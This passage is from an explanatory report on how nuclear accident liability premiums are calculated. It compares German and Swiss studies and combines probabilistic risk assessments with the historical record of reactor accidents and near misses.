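The study also cites accident frequencies from other sources. The German Federal Environment Agency used 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, and ExternE, a European Commission project on the external costs of energy, used 1 in 100,000. The study's own figure for a terrorist attack is 1 in 1,000, although it describes the probability of terrorism as impossible to model. At that rate, the 17 German reactors would together suffer a successful attack about every 59 years.

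These frequencies hardly affect the study's main result. Günther and colleagues did not multiply the loss by its probability. They calculated how much an owner would have to save each year, at 2% interest, to accumulate the whole €6.09 trillion by a chosen date:

annual payment = €6.09 trillion × 0.02 ÷ (1.02^years − 1)

The paper first sets the saving period equal to the average time between accidents. For an accident expected once in 1,000 years, compound interest then reduces the payment to €306 a year, and for most of the paper's accident frequencies the payment is less than a cent. The expected loss at 1 in 1,000 is €6.09 billion a year, 20 million times as much. Because the fund would be nearly empty if the accident came early, the paper then shortens the saving period. Saving the full amount takes €19.5 billion a year per reactor over 100 years, or €556 billion a year over ten.

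Günther and colleagues spread these payments over Germany's nuclear output and got €0.14 to €67.30 per kilowatt-hour. The lower figure is for a single fund shared by all the reactors and filled over 100 years. The higher one is for separate funds, with each of the 17 reactors filling its own in ten years. Such a fund provides money for victims after an accident, but the payments do not measure the risk that a reactor imposes, because they do not depend on how likely an accident is.

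The study's figures give a very different result if the premium equals the expected loss. An average German reactor produced about 8.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If an accident causing €6.09 trillion of damage had a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, the premium would be 74 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would be 0.7 cents at ExternE's frequency and 0.007 cents at the Federal Environment Agency's.

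### A premium close to zero

The Swiss business federation economiesuisse commissioned Hato Schmeiser of the University of St. Gallen, who had co-written the 2009 report, to calculate the premium for new reactors. According to economiesuisse's *Study shows in figures for the first time* (2026), it would be between 0.000009 and 0.00009 centimes per kilowatt-hour. For 30 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, that comes to 2,700 to 27,000 francs a year for the whole country.

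The federation attributes this to the safety of the latest designs. It cites expert estimates that severe releases are 100 times rarer with these designs than at Switzerland's existing plants as originally built, and ten times rarer than at those plants after their safety upgrades. Its summary gives no accident frequency, but we can calculate one from the premium. A reactor producing 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would pay 720 to 7,200 francs a year. If the loss is 100 billion francs, the federation's example, and the premium includes no loading, this corresponds to one such accident every 14 million to 140 million reactor-years. With any loading, the implied frequency would be lower.

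One overlooked cause could change the result, as with the very low core damage frequencies calculated for new designs. A cause with a frequency of 1 in a million would raise the premium to about 15 to 140 times the published one, but that is still only about 0.001 centimes per kilowatt-hour. The claim by economiesuisse that the risk cost is small is therefore better supported than the figure it gives.

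Schmeiser and Gatzert's earlier report includes an example of how an actual price can differ from calculated premiums. Until 2001, the Swiss government charged 1.5 million francs a year for 1 billion francs of cover against risks that private insurers excluded, such as war and extraordinary natural events. Without any loading, that premium would imply one disaster in 667 years.

### Where the difference comes from

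The Leipzig and St. Gallen results differ in what they measure as well as in their inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting with a reactor that has 100 years to fill its own fund. It treats a franc as equal to a euro.

| Calculation | Annual premium per reactor | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig: save €6.09 trillion in 100 years | €19.5 billion | |
| Charge the expected loss at 1 in 100,000 instead | €61 million | 320 times |
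| Reduce the loss to €100 billion | €1 million | 61 times |
| Reduce the frequency to the one implied by the St. Gallen premium | €720 to €7,200 | 140 to 1,400 times |

The saving period therefore accounts for about as much of the gap as the accident probability does. With a ten-year fund, replacing saving with expected loss would reduce the premium by a factor of 9,000. The relative size of the steps also depends on the frequency chosen for the second row. At the Leipzig study's 1 in 1,000 for terrorism, that step would reduce the premium only by a factor of three, and the reduction factor for the last step would be 100 times larger.

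Part of the remaining difference may be real, since the German study covered operating reactors and the Swiss one covered designs not yet built in Switzerland. The premium also depends on the size of the loss assumed. A Swiss disaster scenario that Schmeiser and Gatzert cite put the damage at 4.3 trillion francs, mostly from the loss of land and other resources that people live on, with a probability of 1 in 160,000. The expected loss is 27 million francs a year, thousands of times the premium for a new reactor.

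### One reactor at four accident frequencies

This example fixes the loss and the output to show the effect of accident frequency alone. Suppose a reactor produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year and a severe accident does $20 billion of damage to other people. The insurer covers all of it and, as in the motor example, keeps a quarter of the premium for expenses and profit.

| Accident frequency per reactor-year | Expected loss per year | Annual premium | Premium per kilowatt-hour |
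|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | $26.7 million | 0.33 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | $2.7 million | 0.033 cents |
| 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | $267,000 | 0.0033 cents |
| 1 in a million | $20,000 | $26,700 | 0.00033 cents |

These premiums change in proportion to the assumed loss. With $500 billion of damage, they would range from 8 cents per kilowatt-hour down to 0.008 cents. A tenfold error in the frequency could then decide whether a plant at the top of the table was worth running, but would matter very little at the bottom.

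A small charge per kilowatt-hour can still affect decisions about safety equipment. Dubin and Rothwell's 1987 paper considered a $17 million safety system that would reduce the annual chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. If each accident did $20 billion of damage, the system would save $600,000 a year in expected losses. If the true probabilities were ten times lower, it would save only $60,000 a year.

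They modeled a simpler incentive, a change in what owners must contribute after an accident at any plant. With a maximum contribution of $65 million per reactor, an owner would install the system after 3.6 years if everyone paid the same, or after 1.65 years if installing it reduced the owner's contribution by 30%. Setting such a discount requires only relative estimates of risk.

### Adding risk aversion

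The premium in the table is the same for a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 billion as for a certain loss of $2 million. Most people and companies would pay more than $2 million to avoid the gamble, and an insurer would charge more to accept it.

For a household, the extra amount depends on how much of its wealth is at stake. Economists often assume a relative risk aversion of 2, which means that the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter when wealth doubles. For a rare loss, the household would then pay the expected loss multiplied by

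wealth ÷ (wealth − loss)

A family that could lose half its wealth would pay twice the expected loss, and one that could lose 90% would pay ten times the expected loss. If the whole country shared the damage so that each family lost 1%, the multiple would be only 1.01. Compensation therefore reduces the cost of the risk without reducing the damage. The multiple is the same at every low accident frequency, so including this risk aversion raises all four premiums in the table by the same proportion.

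An insurer's risk loading works differently, because it has to pay for capital. The Swiss energy office commissioned a new formula for its nuclear premiums from an actuarial firm, and Prime Re Solutions' *Neue Bemessungsgrundlage für die Bundesprämie gemäss Kernenergiehaftpflichtgesetzgebung mit expertenbasierten EVT-Modell* (2025) sets it out:

premium = expected loss + 25% of the standard deviation of yearly losses

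For a rare accident of fixed size, the standard deviation is the loss multiplied by the square root of the frequency. An accident that is 100 times rarer therefore has a hundredth of the expected loss but a tenth of the risk loading. Applied to the $20 billion accident, before expenses and profit, the Swiss formula gives these premiums:

| Accident frequency per reactor-year | Expected loss alone, per kilowatt-hour | With the Swiss risk loading |
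|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 cents | 2.2 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.025 cents | 0.65 cents |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0025 cents | 0.20 cents |
| 1 in a million | 0.00025 cents | 0.063 cents |

At a calculated frequency of 1 in a million, the premium is about 250 times the expected loss. A thousandfold reduction in the calculated frequency lowers the expected loss by a factor of 1,000 but the premium by a factor of only 35.

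The energy office chose the 25% by judgment, to produce roughly the loading that Swiss solvency rules would require for policies with a limit of about €1.2 billion. According to Prime Re Solutions, insurers use anything from 10% to 100% and usually keep the figure secret. For the $20 billion accident at 1 in 100,000, the premium is 0.08 cents per kilowatt-hour at 10% and 0.8 cents at 100%. Changing the accident frequency a hundredfold has about the same effect.

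The Swiss government could have charged only the expected loss, because it does not have to set aside capital in advance. Prime Re Solutions argues that taxpayers would then bear the risk of a much larger bill without being paid for it, and that the government would undercut private insurers. The loading still depends on expert scenarios for the size of the damage, which Switzerland's nuclear regulator said it could assess only to a very limited extent.

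## Have accidents been more frequent than predicted?

The premiums calculated for a single reactor differ by factors of thousands, partly because they are based on very different accident frequencies. The world's reactors have run long enough to provide a rough check on those frequencies. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares predicted accidents with actual ones. Risk assessments typically put the chance of core damage at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Even at the higher figure, the industry should have had about one such accident in its first 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. It had three, or five if each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 counts separately. The assessments also implied 0.1 large radioactive releases over that period, but there were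 two to four. Sornette and colleagues found the gap worrying, but warned that such small numbers cannot support broad conclusions.

### Which accidents count

Siu and colleagues collected several accident counts that researchers made after Fukushima. The most inclusive, by Thomas Cochran, lists 11 accidents at reactors that had at some point supplied power to a grid, including experimental ones in California and Michigan. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, includes only commercial reactors and counts eight accidents. These are three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany (1989).

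*Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the French and German cases. At Saint-Laurent, 50 kilograms of more than 100 tons of fuel melted in 1969, and the fuel in one of more than 1,000 channels melted in 1980. At Greifswald, 10 to 30 fuel elements overheated without melting. Leaving these cases out gives a fairer test of a risk assessment, because a core damage frequency refers to widespread fuel damage. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as a single event, and a 1967 melt at a Scottish power reactor.

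| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima's reactors, among boiling-water reactors with similar containments | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| Any reactor that ever supplied a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors, including small melts | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
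| Commercial reactors, serious core damage only | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting's count, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Large release before people could take protective action | 1 | 15,200 | 1 in 15,200 |

The core damage rates differ by a factor of three even without the first row, which covers only the type of reactor that had just failed. Chance adds more uncertainty. Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval, based on four accidents, runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548.

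Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each reactor also contributed its own operating years to the total. This gives the right average number of damaged cores, but a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are only one piece of evidence about how often such a cause arises. For an insurer, the count depends on the contract. An American liability policy covers a whole site, so three meltdowns there would use up only one policy limit. A charge for imposed risk, however, would have to include the damage from all three.

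Large releases are harder to classify. Raju counts five, including Three Mile Island, where very little radioactivity escaped. Siu and colleagues count only Chernobyl as both large and early. They exclude Fukushima because evacuation there began about nine hours before the first large release.

Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, used the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), on which events are rated from 0 to 7 and those at level 4 or above count as accidents. They estimated that five years picked at random from the historical record had a 14% chance of including a level 7 accident somewhere in the world and a 67% chance of including at least one accident of any level. These figures correspond to one level 7 accident every 33 years and one accident of any level every four and a half years. They are not rates per reactor,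 so an insurer could not apply them to a fleet of a different size. INES is also a poor measure of danger, because a single death can put an event at level 4, while a near miss cannot be rated above 3, however close it came to disaster.

All these counts stop soon after Fukushima. About 440 reactors have operated since then, bringing the world total to roughly 21,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025, with no further core melts. Over that total, Raju's eight accidents give a rate of 1 in 2,600 reactor-years, and the five serious ones give 1 in 4,200. If the true rate had still been 1 in 1,900 after 2012, the chance of no core melt in the following 5,700 reactor-years would have been about 5%, compared with 75% at a rate of 1 in 20,000.

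### Combining a calculation with the record

An analyst does not have to choose between the risk assessment and the count. The standard way to combine them treats accidents as Poisson events, which happen independently at a constant average rate. A gamma distribution describes what the analyst believes about that rate beforehand. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a ÷ b. In effect, the analyst treats the risk assessment as if it were a record of a accidents in b reactor-years, and then adds the real record of n accidents in T reactor-years:

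updated frequency = (a + n) ÷ (b + T)

The Reactor Safety Study and recent American assessments both give a core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000. If this counts as one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, adding Raju's eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years gives 9 ÷ 35,247, or 1 in 3,900. The result depends on how much weight the assessment gets. The last column repeats the calculation with three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

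| The assessment counts as | Updated with 8 accidents | Updated with 3 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 accidents in 2,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 1 accident in 20,000 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 10 accidents in 200,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 16,600 |
| 100 accidents in 2 million | 1 in 18,700 | 1 in 19,600 |

This is the credibility formula that American property insurers considered in 1972, with reactor-years in place of premiums. The weight on experience is T ÷ (T + b), or 0.43 in the second row. The Reactor Safety Study stated a margin of a factor of five either way. That is about as wide as a gamma distribution with a equal to 1.5, which puts the study near the second row. If the margin was too narrow, as the study's reviewers believed, the assessment deserves even less weight. For a $500 million policy that any core damage accident would exhaust, raising the annual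 probability of an accident from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 3,900 increases the expected loss from $25,000 to $128,000 a year.

Raju estimates how likely it is that the true accident rate is as low as manufacturers calculate for their new reactors. The published core damage frequencies were 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India, 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 1.4 million for the French EPR. Using a prior that treats all frequencies as equally likely, and counting Fukushima as one accident, Raju finds a probability of 4 in 10²⁴ that the worldwide rate is 1 in 10 million or lower. If safety has improved exponentially with experience, the probability rises only to 2 in 10¹⁷.

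These tiny probabilities are poor evidence about new reactors, because the accidents happened at older plants, for which nobody had calculated a frequency of 1 in 10 million. Raju's model also limits the total improvement since the first commercial reactors to a factor of 50, whereas the EPR's figure is about 740 times lower than the observed average. The model therefore all but rules out the designers' claim before it takes any accident into account. Raju's result shows that the existing fleet was never as safe as designers say new reactors are, but it doesn't show how safe the new reactors will be.

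A fairer test uses frequencies calculated for operating plants and counts only independent accidents with serious core damage. Three such accidents occurred in 15,247 reactor-years. If the true average was one per 10,000 reactor-years, as calculated in American plant examinations in the 1990s, the chance of three or more was about 20%. At one per 20,000 it was 4%, and at one per 100,000 it was about 1 in 1,900. The record is therefore strong evidence against an average as low as one per 100,000 for the world's past reactors, but not against one per 10,000.

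### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues object that every such count treats reactors as if they all had the same design, site and operators and had never changed. Recent assessments of American boiling-water reactors alone range from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 12,500 per reactor-year, and plants in other countries may differ more. Owners have also rebuilt equipment and rewritten procedures after accidents, and sometimes after a risk assessment exposed a weakness. A regulator deciding whether a plant needs another generator can learn little from a world average that includes Chernobyl, whereas a PRA describes that plant in its present state.

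That is a good reason for the NRC to prefer risk assessments, but it matters less to an insurer. An insurance pool that covers a hundred reactors needs its premiums to be right on average, and counting accidents across the whole fleet tests that average even if no single plant matches it. Risk assessments also take many of their failure rates for pumps and valves from data pooled across plants. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the statistics and the assessments should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

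Their point about improvement can be tested. Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at lesser accidents, using two lists. On a list of 16 events from *The Guardian*, the rate stayed at about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, with no sign of learning. On a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the rate fell by a factor of 2.5, from 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010, while the industry's total experience grew more than 150-fold. Neither list is complete. Sovacool's has 54 American accidents, although about 15 would be expected from the rate in other countries, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or were better documented.

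Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, extended Sovacool's list to 174 events. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell until about the time of Chernobyl (1986), then levelled off at roughly one per 400 reactor-years. These studies suggest some improvement, but far less than the hundredfold change that would make the old record irrelevant. But they are only indirect evidence about core damage, because a plant can get better at preventing small failures from leading to core damage without having fewer small failures.

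The assumed trend makes a large difference. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) fitted four models to the same ten accidents, counting Fukushima once.

| Assumption about the accident rate | Estimate for 2010 | Estimate for 2011, after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| It never changes, and a PRA supplies the prior | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
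| It falls steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years count for more than distant ones | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 |

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the fourth model, because a statistical test rejected the assumption that all years should be weighted equally. In that model, Fukushima multiplies the estimated risk by 44, although their abstract gives a factor of ten. At the resulting rate of 1 in 510 reactor-years, 433 reactors would have nearly one core melt a year, but none has occurred since Fukushima. The steady decline in the third model is largely due to accidents before 1970, three of which happened at small experimental reactors. An insurer that used the fourth model instead of the third would have charged 60 times as much in 2011, based on the same ten accidents.

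Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also describe how easy it is to mistake an expected number of accidents for a probability. In 2011 an engineer and an economist divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, and got 1.22 expected accidents. They concluded that a major accident in Europe was certain, but the corresponding probability of at least one is 70%.

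### Fewer accidents, but not smaller ones

Sornette and colleagues also compared the sizes of accidents by plotting the losses from 99 of Sovacool's events against the Reactor Safety Study's property damage curve. They concluded that risk assessments underestimate the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Part of that gap must come from differences in what was counted. Sovacool's figures include damage to the plant and lost production, which the Reactor Safety Study's curve left out, and his list covers other nuclear facilities as well as power reactors.

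Their finding about the distribution of accident costs is more useful for pricing. After Chernobyl, the rate of events fell by about 70%, but the proportion that were very expensive did not change detectably. With the longer list, Wheatley and colleagues found that the typical accident after 1980 cost less than before, while extreme losses became relatively more common. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events.

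On the fitted curve for the period after 1980, a loss ten times larger is only about 3.5 times rarer. The curve has no finite average loss, because each tenfold increase in the largest loss included nearly triples the expected loss. An insurer with a policy limit can still calculate a premium, but a charge for all the damage would depend mostly on the largest loss the analyst chose to include.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima as evidence

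Critics of these counts most want to exclude Chernobyl, because its reactor was a Soviet design with weaknesses that modern reactors do not share. If Fukushima is counted as one accident, excluding Chernobyl and all of Eastern Europe's roughly 2,300 reactor-years lowers the core damage rate only from 1 in 5,100 reactor-years to about 1 in 6,500.

Excluding Chernobyl removes the only large early release from the record. Siu and colleagues estimated the frequency of such releases for American reactors, which had none in 3,840 reactor-years, and got a range from 1 in 500 million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The lower figure comes almost entirely from the analyst's starting assumptions. An insurer that regards Chernobyl as irrelevant therefore has almost no statistical evidence about the accidents that would cost it most.

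Fukushima is harder to dismiss, because it happened to American-designed reactors in a rich democracy. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had protected it against a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that an offshore earthquake could send water to a height of 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked for further study and had not raised its defences when a wave of about 14 metres arrived in March 2011. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that TEPCO and its regulator ignored earlier waves of more than 10 metres in the area, which had become known in the 1980s, after the plant was built.

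The 2008 calculation gave a wave height without a frequency, so it could not be used to estimate a core damage frequency. According to Wheatley and colleagues, PRA specialists say that many assessments cover only normal operation or accidents that start inside the plant, and they blame this narrow scope rather than the method. They may be right, but an accident can lead to liability claims whether or not the assessment covered its cause. For example, an assessment might put core damage from internal causes at 1 in 100,000 a year. If a wave also overtops the sea wall once in 1,000 years and damages the core half the time, the true frequency is about 1 in 2,000 a year. A premium based on the assessment would cover about 2% of the expected loss.

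The tsunami also overcame Fukushima Daiichi's redundancy by disabling 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion. Real assessments allow for failures with a common cause, but mostly causes such as a shared defect or maintenance error. Analysts have to include a flood in the event tree as a separate initiating event, along with everything it would submerge.

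Most assessments also considered one reactor at a time. At Fukushima Daiichi, fuel damage began about 4 hours into the accident in reactor 1, 42 hours in reactor 3 and 77 hours in reactor 2. The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant with four reactors about 10 kilometres to the south. One of its outside power lines survived, and its operators managed to keep all four cores cool. With slightly worse luck, the tsunami could have destroyed seven cores, and if the wave had been lower at Daiichi, it might have destroyed none. Safety estimates based on accident statistics would have differed greatly between these outcomes.

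There had been a warning in 1999, when a high tide and strong winds partly flooded the Blayais plant in France while three reactors were running. Two of them lost all outside power and had to start their diesel generators. No fuel was damaged, so none of the counts of core melts include the event.

### Learning from near misses

A flood like the one at Blayais is a precursor, a real event that would have become a serious accident if further failures had followed. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, describe how analysts use precursors. They match what happened to a sequence in the plant's event tree, mark as failed whatever failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining defences would have failed too. Adding up these probabilities for all precursors gives an estimate of the core damage frequency:

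core damage frequency ≈ sum of the probabilities ÷ reactor-years observed

Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years there are 50 events that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage, and one that had a 1 in 20 chance. These probabilities add up to 0.055, which gives a frequency of about one core-damage accident per 18,000 reactor-years. The method gives an estimate even when no core has melted, although in this case one event accounts for nine-tenths of it.

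In the first American results, the NRC estimated a core damage frequency of 1 in 430 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979, 46 times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. The industry objected that this was far too high. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, identify one source of exaggeration. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a core damage probability of 1 because the core did melt. But the valve that stuck open might have closed, and an analysis of what could have happened should include better outcomes as well as worse ones. The high estimate was still a useful warning. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, two years before it happened at Three Mile Island.

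Wheatley and colleagues made new estimates from precursors in four regions, and added the contribution of the major accidents separately.

| Region | Reactor-years | Frequency from precursors | Added by major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole history | 4,300 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,300 |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 1 in 17,000 | none |
| Northern and Western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1 in 9,000 | none |
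| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 830 |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 2,300 |

The American estimate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, and its recent level is close to what plant owners calculate. This drop is the best evidence for the NRC's claim that safety has improved, and it is much larger than the change in counts of minor accidents. The estimates for other countries are very rough because they rely on converting INES scores into probabilities.

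The precursor estimates are not fully independent of plant owners' figures, because an analyst needs a risk assessment to calculate how close each event came to core damage. A hazard missing from the model is therefore also missing from that calculation. Between 2000 and 2010, the NRC's models did not cover 30% of the significant American precursors. Near misses during ordinary operation had also given little indication of what a tsunami would do. In the row for Japan, South Korea and India, the precursors give 1 in 7,000, and the events at the two Fukushima plants add more than eight times as much.

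Precursors can also reveal connections between safety systems that the models miss. Ayoub and colleagues found events in which one cause, such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture, affected several different safety systems. Most assessments don't include this possibility. They estimate that between 0.02% and 2% of a system's failures may have a cause that also disables another system. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. Shared causes alone would make that chance between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 500,000.

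### Prices based on the record

Both sides of this debate have converted their accident frequencies into a cost per kilowatt-hour. Wheatley and colleagues use what they consider a cautious core damage frequency for Western reactors, 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, and an average cost of $100 billion per accident. This gives an expected damage of $10 million per reactor-year, or 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Raju uses the observed rate of large releases, 1 in 3,049 reactor-years, and a loss of $200 billion, one of the higher estimates for Fukushima. This gives 0.56 rupees per kilowatt-hour, which is about 0.9 cents at Raju's exchange rate and roughly a tenth of the cost of electricity. Raju's result is nine times higher; the accident frequency accounts for a factor of 3.3, and most of the rest comes from the assumed loss.

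Raju also argues that the nuclear industry does not believe its own risk assessments. Indian law caps compensation at about 25 billion rupees. At the accident frequency calculated for Kudankulam, 1 in 10 million per year, the expected loss would be 2,500 rupees a year, or roughly $40. Foreign suppliers nevertheless refused to build reactors in India unless the law protected them from liability. Their refusal shows that a very low calculated frequency was not enough to persuade the companies that knew the designs best to accept the risk. It is weaker evidence that they disbelieved the calculation, because any insurer would charge more than the expected loss to keep the full amount available, and suppliers may have feared that a future government would ignore the cap.

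## How should a price allow for error in the model?

The accident record is a reason to distrust very low calculated frequencies, but it is too short to replace them, especially for new designs. An insurer that starts from a calculated frequency therefore has to decide how much to add in case that frequency is wrong. The insurer can calculate part of this addition from the published margin of error, but the rest depends on judgments about errors that nobody has found yet.

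### Three kinds of uncertainty

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2017 guidance for analysts distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a risk assessment:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as how often a pump fails or an operator makes a mistake.
- Model uncertainty arises where analysts could represent part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly right. They may not know, for example, how a coolant pump's seals behave without cooling.
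- Completeness uncertainty concerns what the assessment leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, such as ageing or the quality of management, for which analysts have no agreed method. Others are failures that nobody has thought of.

The error band around a published core damage frequency usually reflects only uncertainty in the model's inputs. To assess uncertainty in the model itself, analysts typically choose one approach and repeat the calculation with others to see how much the result changes. NUREG-1150, for example, gave separate results for two sets of earthquake estimates. An insurer needs a single premium, so it would have to decide how much weight to give each result.

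Analysts may leave out alternative models if they use a consensus model, which has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. This makes assessments easier to compare, but if the consensus model is wrong, every assessment that uses it contains the same error. El-Shanawany's *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* cites case studies in which model uncertainty was orders of magnitude larger than parameter uncertainty. In such cases, the published uncertainty band leaves out most of the possible error.

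Analysts can calculate an upper limit on the extra risk from known omissions. The commission accepts that no analysis can cover unknown failures, and relies on safety margins, defence in depth and monitoring instead. Those measures may prevent an unforeseen accident, but an insurer can't use them to calculate how much to add to the premium.

### Why a premium needs the mean

Suppose an insurer thinks that a plant's accident frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year. If it covers many such plants and half are of each kind, it will pay for about one accident every 2,000 plant-years. The premium therefore has to cover the average of the two frequencies. A premium based on their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1 in 10,000, would bring in only a fifth of the money needed.

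The same problem arises with the log-normal distributions that risk analysts use. If σ is the standard deviation of the frequency's natural logarithm, a frequency z standard deviations above the middle is e^(σz) times the median. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so

95th percentile ÷ median = e^(1.645σ)

To find the mean, multiply each value e^(σz) by the height of the bell curve at that point, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and add up the results. Because σz − z²/2 equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2, the product is the same bell curve moved up by σ and multiplied by e^(σ²/2). The mean is therefore e^(σ²/2) times the median. If k is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, σ is ln k ÷ 1.645, and

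mean ÷ median = e^((ln k)² ÷ 5.41)

When k is 10, ln k is 2.30 and the exponent is 0.98, so the mean is 2.7 times the median. Raising k to 100 doubles ln k and quadruples the exponent to 3.9, so the mean becomes 50 times the median.

| 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the true frequency is below the mean | Share of the mean from values above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
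| 5 | 1.6 | 69% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76% | 40% |
| 30 | 8.5 | 85% | 66% |
| 100 | 50 | 92% | 88% |

Siu and colleagues remark that the mean has no everyday intuitive meaning, although regulators find it useful. For an insurer, the mean determines the expected loss. But when the distribution is wide, most of the expected loss comes from frequencies above the published band, where the shape of the curve is little more than an assumption made for convenience.

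NUREG-1150 estimated a median core damage frequency for Surry of 1 in 43,000 per reactor-year, with a 95th percentile 5.6 times as high. From these figures, the formula gives a mean 1.7 times the median, or 1 in 25,000, which matches the mean in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of core damage frequency, Surry, Unit 1 internal events appendices*. If any core damage accident would exhaust a $500 million policy, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. An insurer that used the median would base its price on an expected loss of only $11,600 a year.

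If the band is too narrow, as the Lewis group thought the 1975 ranges were, the correction is larger. If the median stays the same and the 95th percentile is 20 times the median, the expected loss is $61,000. If it is 100 times the median, the expected loss is $585,000, which implies core damage once in about 850 reactor-years. At that rate, the 95 American reactors would have such an accident about every nine years, but they have had none since 1979. This record limits how high the average risk across the fleet can be, although one plant could still be that dangerous.

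The difference also matters when an insurer adds up accident scenarios, because the sum of the means is the mean of the total, but the sum of the medians is generally not its median. Suppose ten scenarios each have a median frequency of 1 in a million and a 95th percentile 100 times as high. The medians sum to 1 in 100,000, but the mean of the total is 1 in 2,000.

Shared inputs raise the mean further. Suppose two identical pumps have the same unknown failure rate, with a 95th percentile ten times the median. Even if the pumps fail independently, the average chance of losing both is seven times the square of the average failure rate, because if the rate is high, it is high for both. The NRC expects analysts to allow for this effect where it is significant.

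### The chance that the calculation is wrong

All these corrections assume that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give its probability on the condition that their argument is correct. The full probability has two parts:

P(accident) = P(accident if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

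In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million.

The same arithmetic applies to a reactor with a calculated accident frequency of 1 in 10 million a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the true frequency is then 1 in 10,000:

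(0.0000001 × 0.99) + (0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.0000011

The total is 11 times the calculated frequency. For an accident that does $20 billion of damage, the expected damage rises from $2,000 to $22,000 a year, and 91% of the $22,000 comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. For an operating plant with a calculated frequency of 1 in 20,000, the same assumptions raise the frequency by only 1%.

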